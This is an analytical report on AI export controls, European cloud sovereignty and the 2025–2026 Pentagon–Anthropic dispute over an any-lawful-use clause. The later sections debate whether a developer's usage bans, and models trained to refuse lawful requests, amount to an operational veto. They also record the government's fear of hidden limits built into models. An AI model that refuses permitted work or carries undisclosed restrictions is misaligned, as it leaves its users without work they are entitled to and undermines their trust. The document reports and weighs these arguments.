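A license controls where a chip goes first, but the buyer can ship it elsewhere afterward. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have some way of detecting such transfers. The options include data center inspections, statements by the companies involved and signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

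The signal method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a code that only it can produce. Signals cover about 200 kilometers of optical fiber per millisecond, so the time taken gives an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Abu Dhabi within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometers away. A chip in Beijing, about 6,000 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, would need at least 60 milliseconds. A slow response doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because network congestion also causes delay.

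The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that it could meet them. Nvidia did not comment.

The method can't work on an air-gapped network, where a chip can't answer an outside server. A foreign defense ministry with such a network would have to admit inspectors or vouch for its own chips. The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 specifies "periodic" inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objected that a smuggler could move the evidence before a scheduled visit. The objection is sound, and arms inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

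The bill was not law in early December 2026, but lawmakers were considering adding it and two other chip security bills to the annual defense act. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chair Tim Scott signaled support for a group of chip measures that committee members wanted in the act, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

| Instrument | What it controls | Who can cut off the buyer | How compliance is checked | What the foreign side conceded |
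|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 assurances, 2024 | Shared technology, with chips under separate licenses | Microsoft, or Commerce by refusing licenses | Each company gives assurances to its own government | Removal of Huawei equipment and sale of Chinese stakes |
| Diffusion rule, 2025 (never enforced) | Chips and some unpublished weights | Commerce, by refusing licenses | License conditions | Nothing |
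| Gulf agreements, 2025 | Chips and who runs the data centers | Commerce for new chips, American operators for cloud services | Security and reporting requirements | American operators and protection against diversion |
| Export program, 2025 | Packages of chips, cloud services and models | The American suppliers, or Commerce | Existing export rules | Dependence on American suppliers |
| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 (lifted) | Access to two models, including by staff | Anthropic, on Commerce's orders | Anthropic blocked everyone | Nothing |
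| Chip rule, November 2026 | Chips and large-scale remote use of them | Commerce, for new chips | Sellers must know their customers, and report some sales | Nothing |
| Chip Security Act (bill) | The location of exported chips | Nobody directly | Inspections, company statements or signals | Checks on its own territory |

### What current law lets Washington cut off

Suppose a foreign defense ministry runs an American model on 500 American chips in its own building and uses a newer model on the developer's servers in Virginia. Relations with Washington then break down.

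The US government has clear legal authority to refuse licenses for more chips. The ministry would feel the effect slowly, as its chips aged and its rivals bought better ones. The ministry might also be unable to get the next version of the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that giving a foreigner access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology, which export law covers.

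Ending the ministry's access to the model in Virginia would take effect at once, but the legal basis is much weaker. A user receives answers from the model and never sees the weights. BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this power. The government could argue that access amounts to release because a user can ask a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers, a technique called distillation. This argument is doubtful, according to the Harvard essay, since the rules do not treat an ordinary program's source code as released merely because someone might laboriously reconstruct it.

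The courts have not settled the question. An American company with employees in Canada sued over the June order. Rep. Liccardo's office asked in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the required interagency and public notice process. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). Sanctions law may provide a stronger legal basis for acting against a hostile country. US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute behind them protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

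Washington cannot use export law to switch off the 500 chips or delete the weights on the ministry's servers. It can only outlaw certain uses and punish companies within its reach. Under the November rule, data centers that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions", which could prevent them from buying new chips.

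Washington could use a developer's own controls to cut off a foreign government's model. If the ministry's copy needed a new key every year, for example, Washington could order the developer not to send one. It would probably have a better legal case than it had in June, because BIS tolerated remote access on the assumption that the foreign user received no software license key. A foreign buyer that trusts its supplier never to disable the model by choice therefore still has to judge whether the supplier could do so on US government orders.

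### China's draft controls

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases is exempt. Until the list is final, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

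The Chinese draft is nearly the opposite of the American position in June, when the United States restricted remote access. A foreign government could freely send prompts to a restricted model in China, but the developer would need permission to install the model in that government's own building. China would thus limit the deployments that foreign governments could control themselves. The Chinese ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export, and buyers could still use Chinese models whose weights are already public.

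### The case for control and the objections

The security argument for keeping control is that some mistakes cannot be reversed. Nobody can recall model weights once a rival has copied them, and a hostile military can train a model on chips in a friendly country without the host's knowledge. A buyer's promises cannot rule this out, because the buyer may have weak security or ties to a rival, as the UAE still has military ties with China. Models that can find and exploit unknown software flaws increase the danger because a single user could do harm within hours. On this view, a government that supplies such technology has a duty to keep some way of stopping its use.

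American officials can also respond to the charge of hypocrisy by pointing out that Hegseth objected to unelected executives limiting the armed forces, whereas an elected government decides on export controls. But the officials and voters of Abu Dhabi, London or Jakarta did not elect that government. An interruption would harm them and they would have no vote on it, which is similar to the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic.

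Recipients often accept the aim of US controls but dispute the method. Emirati officials agreed with the security grounds for the controls but resented how Washington applied them and classified their country, according to *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Recipients had stronger grounds to object to the June order, which came without warning in a confidential letter and treated allies and adversaries alike. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

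Critics also argue that such controls push buyers toward other suppliers, especially Chinese ones. The UAE's conduct so far is evidence against this. It waited through months of delay for American chips and gave up Huawei equipment to get them, even as China pressed for influence in the region. The chips were so much better than the alternatives that Washington could attach conditions. The United States has less of an advantage in models, because buyers can download capable Chinese ones. Buyers may worry more about an overnight shutdown than a slow license, since a ministry can plan around a late delivery. In Europe, where governments already feared American legal demands for their data under the CLOUD Act, the June order strengthened the case for suppliers outside American control.

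## European demands for AI beyond the reach of United States law, 2025 to 2026

The United States government could order an American supplier of cloud services or AI to hand over a European government's data or to stop serving that government. These two risks need different defenses. Encryption can hide the data from the supplier, but the supplier could still shut off the service. A spare copy of the software may keep the service running, but it does not make the data confidential.

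### Orders to hand over data

Under the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from any company under US jurisdiction, wherever the company stores it. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanied a proposed cloud law, explains that the act applies to criminal cases and that investigators need a warrant to obtain the contents of communications. The act also covers foreign companies with enough of a presence in the United States for its courts to claim jurisdiction, so a European cloud provider with a large American business may have to comply.

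Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act separately lets the attorney general and the director of national intelligence order American communications companies to supply information on foreigners abroad for intelligence purposes. A French Senate report adds Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering, to the list of American rules that threaten the secrecy of cloud data. The US government can use these powers without asking a European court.

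A defense ministry that uses an AI model on an American company's servers exposes the plans and questions its staff type into the model, as well as its stored files. Six months of prompts could show which ports a navy was studying and what it did not know about them.

### The prosecutor's email account

On February 6, 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to Khan, who then lost his Microsoft email account. The court's staff and Microsoft disagree about who cut it off.

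Court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, as Quell (2025) reported in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*. Khan had to move to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft did not respond to the Associated Press's request for comment.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, later said that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Smith did not deny that Khan had been disconnected. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* reported that Microsoft had stayed in contact with the court during the disconnection. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that Microsoft itself suspended Khan's account after consulting the court. Microsoft has since told a British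 parliamentary committee that the court made the decisions about user access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. It also apologized to the committee for an inaccuracy in its earlier evidence.

Smith was right that the court kept its Microsoft services, and the staff were right that one of its officials lost an account. The accounts differ on whether Microsoft or the court decided to close it. That matters less to a government choosing a supplier than it does for Microsoft's reputation, because even if the court's own administrators closed the account, they did so after American sanctions had made it unlawful for Microsoft to serve Khan.

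### What American suppliers promised and could not guarantee

Microsoft had begun to reassure European customers before the Associated Press story appeared. On April 30, 2025, it promised to fight in court any government order to suspend its European cloud operations. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if a court forced it to stop operating there. After the Khan case it changed its policies, according to Satariano and Smialek. Its Sovereign Public Cloud is meant to keep customers' data in Europe, have European staff control access and let customers control encryption, according to BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle*. Amazon promised that staff living in the EU would have their own copy of the source code for its separate European cloud.

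On June 10, 2025, French senators questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, about data that public bodies store with Microsoft through UGAP, the state's central purchasing agency. They asked whether he could guarantee under oath that the data would never go to American authorities without French permission. Carniaux replied, "No, I cannot guarantee it," according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quoted another statement from the hearing, "If we are compelled, we provide the data."

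That testimony was about disclosure, but the promise to resist a shutdown order in court also has a weakness, because a company must normally obey an order until a judge suspends it. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on the day of the June 2026 order, which lasted 18 days, too short for an ordinary lawsuit to make much progress.

### How the European Union scores a cloud

In October 2025 the European Commission opened a tender for cloud services for EU institutions and tried to make sovereignty measurable. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) sets eight objectives and rates bidders on each, using a scale called the Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Levels (SEAL). A bidder that falls below the required level on any objective is excluded.

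| Level | Who controls the service | Winners of the EU tender, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0, no sovereignty | Non-EU companies, under foreign law | Not eligible |
| SEAL-1, jurisdictional | Non-EU companies; EU law applies but is hard to enforce | Not eligible |
| SEAL-2, data | Non-EU companies have indirect control; EU law is enforceable | Proximus and partners |
| SEAL-3, digital resilience | Non-EU companies have marginal control | Post Telecom and partners, STACKIT, Scaleway |
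| SEAL-4, full | The EU alone, with no critical foreign dependency | None |

Bidders that meet the minimum also receive a score, which counts toward the quality of their bid:

sovereignty score = sum over the eight objectives of (points earned ÷ maximum points) × weight

The supply chain counts for 20 percent of the score. Strategic, operational and technological sovereignty count for 15 percent each, while law, security, and data and AI count for 10 percent each. Environmental sustainability counts for 5 percent. A cloud that earned no points on law and full marks on everything else would score 90 percent, so the minimum levels matter more than the score. The Commission said it gave law and security low weights because the tender already had safeguards in those areas.

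The framework has 48 criteria, according to the European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). For several of them, assessors ask how far a bidder's AI models are trained and hosted under EU control, whether the bidder could keep the service running if told to suspend it, and whether it could write its own security patches without a foreign vendor.

The Commission awarded the contracts, worth €180 million, to four groups in April 2026. They run for six years, according to The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026). Three of the groups develop their own technology. The fourth, led by the Belgian company Proximus, uses services from the French AI developer Mistral and from S3NS, a joint venture between the defense company Thales and Google Cloud. Only EU companies operate the group's Google-based system. The Commission's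 *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) concluded that foreign technology can meet the minimum when Europeans run it under strict rules.

The same announcement described services at SEAL-3 as immune from supply chain disruption by non-EU parties. This appears to conflict with the Commission's own scale, which requires European chips only at SEAL-4.

### The proposed cloud and AI law

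The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on June 3, 2026, nine days before the order against Fable. The act would apply a similar approach to public bodies across the EU. It would require member states to assess the sovereignty risks of the cloud services behind critical public services, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*.

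The act has four levels of its own. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarizes them:

1. The infrastructure is in the EU.
2. The provider can show that it is independent of countries outside the EU.
3. The provider meets EU requirements on ownership, control and staff.
4. The supply chain is transparent and under control, with no foreign interference. Defense belongs here.

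*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion 2026), written with Zuzanna Warso of the policy group Open Future, argued that the act would probably preserve the status quo. About 70 percent of public-sector activities would fall under level 1, which an American company can meet with a data center in Frankfurt. Level 2 would still allow "sovereign" services that involve the big American cloud providers. Level 3 generally excludes foreign control, but the Commission could later make an exception for an "associated" country. The act also leaves hardware out of the assessment, so even a level 4 service could run entirely on American chips. In this respect the proposed law is weaker than the Commission's own tender, which gives the supply chain, including hardware, the largest weight.

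Industry groups have pushed for less restrictive rules. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecom operators, asked for "ambitious but proportionate sovereignty requirements". The German industry association Bitkom wants the framework to stay open to trusted partners (*Cloud AI Development Act*). The groups that object to the proposal as discriminatory are mostly from outside the EU, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

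The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must both approve the act. Parliament presented a report on it on November 11, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). A week later, Parliament's research service still listed the act as in progress.

France already has stricter rules, which require sensitive public data to stay on services certified under a national scheme called SecNumCloud. The providers are either EU companies or joint ventures with American ones. A French bill would originally have gone further by making public buyers exclude foreign laws with extraterritorial reach from their cloud contracts. According to a National Assembly report, the Senate's law committee tied the bill to existing French rules instead because the first version raised problems under procurement law.

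### French and German defense choices

The French armed forces chose a French supplier, Mistral. Their AI agency, AMIAD, signed a preliminary agreement with the company in March 2025, according to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces. A three-year framework agreement followed on December 16, and the ministry announced it on January 8, 2026, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* (2026). The agreement gives the armed forces access to Mistral's models, software and services. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reported that the Atomic Energy Commission, the national aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service may also use them.

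Mistral said it would fine-tune models for the ministry and that its systems would run "on France's own infrastructure", according to Marchandon of Reuters. France's civilian ministries were also trying Mistral's technology. The French Ministry of the Economy's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) set terms for a trial of the Mistral Medium model across several ministries.

No American developer controls the French ministry's model, so the United States government cannot order one to switch it off. Like the Pentagon, the ministry still relies on a private company for the next version, but that company is subject to French law.

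In May 2025 BWI, the German armed forces' IT company, announced an agreement with Google Cloud for two separate air-gapped installations of Google's cloud, isolated from outside networks and due by the end of 2027. If the US government ordered Google to abandon the contract, the installations should keep working, but BWI would lose updates and support. In exchange for that risk, the armed forces get a broader set of tools than European companies usually offer.

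### What each safeguard blocks

Suppose a European ministry uses an American AI model for planning and adds one safeguard at a time. In the last row, the ministry replaces the model itself.

| Safeguard | Demand for data | Order to stop the service | Loss of model updates | Loss of chip supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center in Europe | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
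| Keys held by the customer | Blocked for stored files, but not for prompts in use | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| European operator | Blocked if the operator is outside US jurisdiction | Blocked for a time | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Code in escrow | Not blocked | Partly blocked, if engineers can run the code | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| European model on the ministry's servers | Blocked, because no supplier holds the data | Blocked | Blocked, while the developer can train new models | Not blocked |

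A local data center offers European governments the least protection from American control. The CLOUD Act covers data controlled by an American company even when it is stored in Europe, and the company can disable a European customer's account from the United States.

Encryption keys held by the customer protect stored files well, because a supplier that obeys a warrant can hand over only encrypted data. They protect a working AI service less well, because models in ordinary use cannot read encrypted text, so the server has to decrypt each prompt. Some processors can shield data from the server's operator during that step, but the customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is usually American.

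When a European company such as S3NS runs the system, Google's employees have no access to it, so an order to Google should not produce the ministry's data. The service would also keep running after a break with Google until it needed a software fix. But companies outside the United States may also comply with American sanctions. Quell reported that Khan's bank accounts in Britain were blocked along with his email address. An American company can also buy a European provider. The European Commission pointed to the American company Kyndryl's planned takeover of Solvinity, a Dutch provider that hosts part of the system 16.5 million people use to prove their identity to the tax office and other agencies.

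Code in escrow is a copy that a third party holds and releases if the supplier stops the service. The copy helps only if somebody can run it, and engineers who had never worked on a system as large as Microsoft's cloud could need months to learn how. An AI model's abilities are in its weights rather than in the code, so a ministry that wanted to keep its model would need the weights in escrow too, along with servers large enough to run them.

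A European model on the French ministry's own servers addresses both legal fears but still depends on American hardware. American companies design nearly all the advanced chips that train and run large models, and the French military bought its classified AI supercomputer, Asgard, from the French operator Orange and the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise. If the US government refused export licenses for new chips, Mistral would be affected sooner than the ministry, because a developer needs large numbers of them to keep up with its competitors. The ministry's current model would keep running, but its successors would fall behind.

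### What independence would cost

In its assessment, the Commission estimates that moving an application from one cloud to another costs €20,000 to €50,000 for a small application, about €200,000 for a medium one and €500,000 for a large one. At those rates, a ministry with 200 small applications, 40 medium ones and 10 large ones would pay €17 million to €23 million. Under an option that made sovereignty assessments mandatory, the Commission expected 6,400 public bodies to spend €3 billion to €15 billion in total on moving critical applications, or roughly €0.5 million to €2.3 million each.

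The Commission points out that its proposals would not force anyone to move, that agencies often change providers anyway when contracts expire, and that moving to a sovereign cloud costs about as much as moving to any other. These points are fair for a single application, but less reassuring to an agency that would otherwise have renewed its contract and moved nothing.

European clouds also offer fewer services. OVHcloud and Scaleway each sell about 80, compared with about 200 from Amazon. Most businesses would not notice, because they mainly use email, office software, storage, databases and computing power, which European companies provide well. But the Commission found that the gaps include built-in platforms for developing and running AI, so agencies that want a sovereign cloud for AI are more likely to notice them than agencies that want one for email. The gap will be hard to close.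 Google spent $9.6 billion on data centers in the third quarter of 2025 alone, while OVHcloud made €361 million of capital investments in its whole 2025 financial year. Mistral has warned that a shortage of data centers could hold back AI development in Europe.

There is little good evidence on how many public buyers would accept these costs. The Commission cites a survey in which 84 percent of European cloud users were using or planning to use sovereign services, but it does not say how many people answered or how many worked for governments. In the Commission's own consultation, 15 of the 17 small companies that replied (88 percent) and 15 of the 49 large ones (31 percent) supported a sovereignty requirement for public purchases, but none of these companies was a public buyer.

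The Dutch parliament has called on the government to rely less on American cloud providers. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined 1,588 of the government's cloud services and found that more than half came from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

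## The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use, July 2025 to March 2026

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to use Anthropic's AI in its work. The two sides disagreed over two uses of Claude that Anthropic would not allow, and on March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. The fullest public record of the dispute is an August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which sets out the uncontested facts.

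### The negotiations

The Pentagon also chose Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). Anthropic had a head start on classified work because its models had already reached classified networks through Palantir and Amazon, and the Pentagon had granted it a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Throughout this time, the usage policy that Anthropic's partners had accepted contained the two limits that later led to the dispute, and the Pentagon did not treat them as a security risk.

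In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon said Anthropic would first have to remove all its usage restrictions. It wanted to replace them with an any-lawful-use clause, a contract term that lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, regardless of the developer's usage policy. The clause would also cover the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors.

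Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The court's order does not list the restrictions Anthropic gave up.

Both bans were narrow. The surveillance ban did not protect foreigners. The weapons ban covered only systems that attack without human intervention, so Claude could still propose targets for a commander to approve. The *Washington Post* reported that Claude was proposing targets in the US campaign against Iran (cited in Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*).

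Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months, starting on December 4. Amodei wrote on January 15 that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

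### Hegseth's order of January 9

While these talks continued, Hegseth turned the demand into general policy. In the Department of War's January 9 AI strategy, he gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He also wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications."

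Tillipman reads that sentence as covering technical limits as well as contractual ones. On this reading, a supplier that accepted the clause but delivered a model trained to refuse certain lawful requests would still not comply. That seems right when a refusal or filter enforces a company's policy, but it is less clear when a model declines a task because it cannot do it well.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a standard clause, five months after the deadline. In February 2026 Lee and colleagues described the wording as not yet public. On October 20 the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent out template language for AI contracts. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the templates carry out President Trump's requirement that models be truthful and ideologically neutral, but did not mention a lawful-use term among them.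 The Pentagon may have circulated a clause privately or negotiated the wording one contract at a time.

The General Services Administration proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies soon after Hegseth's order. Its draft would have stopped models from refusing a request because of a supplier's "discretionary policies", according to Tillipman. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the agency made several changes before its AI clause took effect on October 19.

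### The ultimatum and the designation

Both sides argued their case publicly. Amodei called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies in a long essay published in January, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on February 12. News reports quoted Hegseth as refusing to use models "that won't allow you to fight wars."

The two men met on February 24. This account of the meeting comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it in court. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, that none had raised such concerns, and that its suppliers would never hold a veto over it. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

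Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Under that law, he would declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

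The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one would have treated Anthropic as too dangerous to use and the other as a supplier the Pentagon could not afford to lose. A buyer can value a product while distrusting its maker, but compelling a company to supply a model makes little sense if the buyer really expects sabotage. The District Court later cited the threat of compulsion as evidence that the Pentagon did not fear sabotage.

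On February 26 Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He added that the company had never objected to a particular military operation or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation. He also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic, effective immediately. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

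Michael signed a four-page risk memorandum on March 2, Hegseth formally made the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received a letter on March 4. The letter was narrower than Hegseth's earlier post. It excluded Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons. It did not require a company that sewed army uniforms to stop using Claude for its payroll, as the post would have.

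The parties were still negotiating on the morning of March 4, when Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier he had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat. The parties never signed, and Anthropic sued on March 9. The District Court ruled for the company in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September on a designation under a separate statute.

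### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon mainly argued that elected officials, not company executives, should set the rules for the armed forces. In its view, the Constitution, surveillance statutes and the law of armed conflict already restrict what an officer may do with any tool, and a supplier's policy adds rules that no voter approved, written for the supplier's own reasons. In one email, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases."

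The problem grows with the number of suppliers. An officer might use one company's model to sort reports, another's to plan a route and a third's to look for targets. If each company had its own list of forbidden uses, staff would have to check three policies before acting, and those policies might define terms such as "surveillance" differently. A single legal standard is much easier to teach and enforce.

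Michael's second argument was that a commander cannot stop to ask a company's permission. The crew of a warship under attack by dozens of drones, for example, may have only seconds to respond, which is too little time to call a company executive in California. In his memorandum, he accused Anthropic of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain." He later explained the accusation in a court declaration, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits.

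Anthropic may have meant the offer as a concession, since exceptions would loosen the ban. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But even if Michael misread Anthropic's motives, his practical objection stands, because an exception that requires a phone call is useless in an emergency.

The Pentagon also pointed to a conversation in which, according to Michael, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The executive was talking to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software, and US forces were fighting at the time. Michael considered the use clearly permitted under the existing contract, so he could reasonably wonder how Anthropic would respond to a disputed use.

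This is the weakest part of the Pentagon's evidence. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, thought the operation was wrong, or had some other concern. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use. Before the February 27 orders, Amodei confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

These arguments reflected the government's fear of what a disapproving supplier might do. The government claimed that Anthropic could build undisclosed limits into its models to enforce its "private view of morality", as Lawfare summarized the case, and that these limits could endanger troops and civilians. The military's reliance on Claude heightened this fear. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic tried to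 withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued first that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. Language models sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend, which is more dangerous when nobody supervises them. An analyst may notice that Claude has misread a report before anyone acts on it, but nobody would have the chance to catch a misidentified target if Claude controlled the weapon. Even a large model made legal errors in the WARBENCH tests, which gives the argument some support, although that model was Qwen, not Claude.

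The developer knows its model's failures better than any customer does, which is a good reason to take its warning seriously. The Pentagon could reply that it tests models itself and knows far more about weapons, and point out that the argument gets weaker as models improve. A ban based on reliability ought to include a test that a later version of the model could pass.

The surveillance argument would apply even to a reliable model. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address." An agency might lawfully hold millions of public posts, photographs and commercial records, but its analysts could study only a few of the people in them closely. A model could assemble a profile of every person, including their friends, movements and political views, without the agency collecting anything new. Legislators may never have considered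 that combined result. Anthropic also warned that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user had intended.

One possible answer is that Congress should fix such gaps in the law. Anthropic would only be refusing to help the government use them in the meantime, which is a more modest position than claiming to write the law. But the refusal also affects policy if the company supplies the best model available.

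Anthropic's remaining argument was that a supplier may decline work. It told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created the company. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the government could simply not buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs. Amodei's offers to help with a transfer make this argument more persuasive, because a company trying to coerce the military would not help it leave.

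A right to decline does not oblige the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms, and both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Anthropic objected to the penalties that went beyond that choice, including the attempt to cut it off from every military contractor. Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic in October 2026, arguing that the Pentagon had never explained why it needed to conduct mass domestic surveillance or how it could do so lawfully (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). They also said the Pentagon had not reconciled lethal autonomous weapons with a US commitment to follow international law in its military use of AI.

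### Whether a limit agreed in advance is a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." A veto is normally the power to stop a particular decision when somebody makes it. But the Pentagon knows about a contractual ban before an operation starts, so it can plan to use another model, ordinary software or people for the forbidden task and go ahead without Claude.

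Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the ban during an operation, so it would have had to rely on the contract. Under ordinary federal contracts, Tillipman writes, a supplier in a dispute typically has to keep working and seek money later. The July 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", a more flexible type of agreement in which the parties negotiate their own dispute procedure. In either case, a remedy would probably come after the operation ended.

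The Pentagon can still make a serious argument that a military that keeps its promises will obey a contract even if the supplier cannot check. Its lawyers may therefore stop an officer from using Claude for something that Congress allows. If no other model does the job as well, the ban limits the operation in practice. The term "mass surveillance" could also mean watching a million people or a thousand, and a supplier with the final say on its meaning can widen the ban after signing.

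| Contract term | Who decides during an operation | How the limit can change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ban on a defined use | The military, applying the contract | Both sides agree |
| Ban with exceptions granted by the developer | The developer, if the military asks for an exception | Both sides agree, or the developer grants an exception |
| Ban with exceptions granted by a senior official | The official, who tells the developer afterward | Both sides agree, or the official grants an exception |
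| Any lawful use | The military and its lawyers | Congress, the courts or the executive branch changes the rules |

Only the second arrangement gives the developer something close to an operational veto, and it matches Michael's account of the December meeting. The third would have met Michael's objection about emergencies while keeping the ban as the normal rule. It would not have satisfied Hegseth, who objected to a company setting any limit beyond the law and used "veto" to mean any such limit. His accusation was therefore more about who had authority than about how Anthropic's terms worked.

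*Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that an any-lawful-use clause also shifts responsibility for managing risks to the government. A developer that bans a use is warning its customer about the product. If the Pentagon insists on permission for every lawful use, it has to find out for itself which ones the model cannot handle.

### How stable a limit "lawful" is

The Pentagon's offer amounted to a promise to obey the law, so its value depends on how firmly the law restricts each of the two disputed uses. The law restricts one more firmly than the other.

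The Pentagon itself wrote many of the detailed US rules on autonomous weapons. The defense secretary can change its main policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The same memorandum rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

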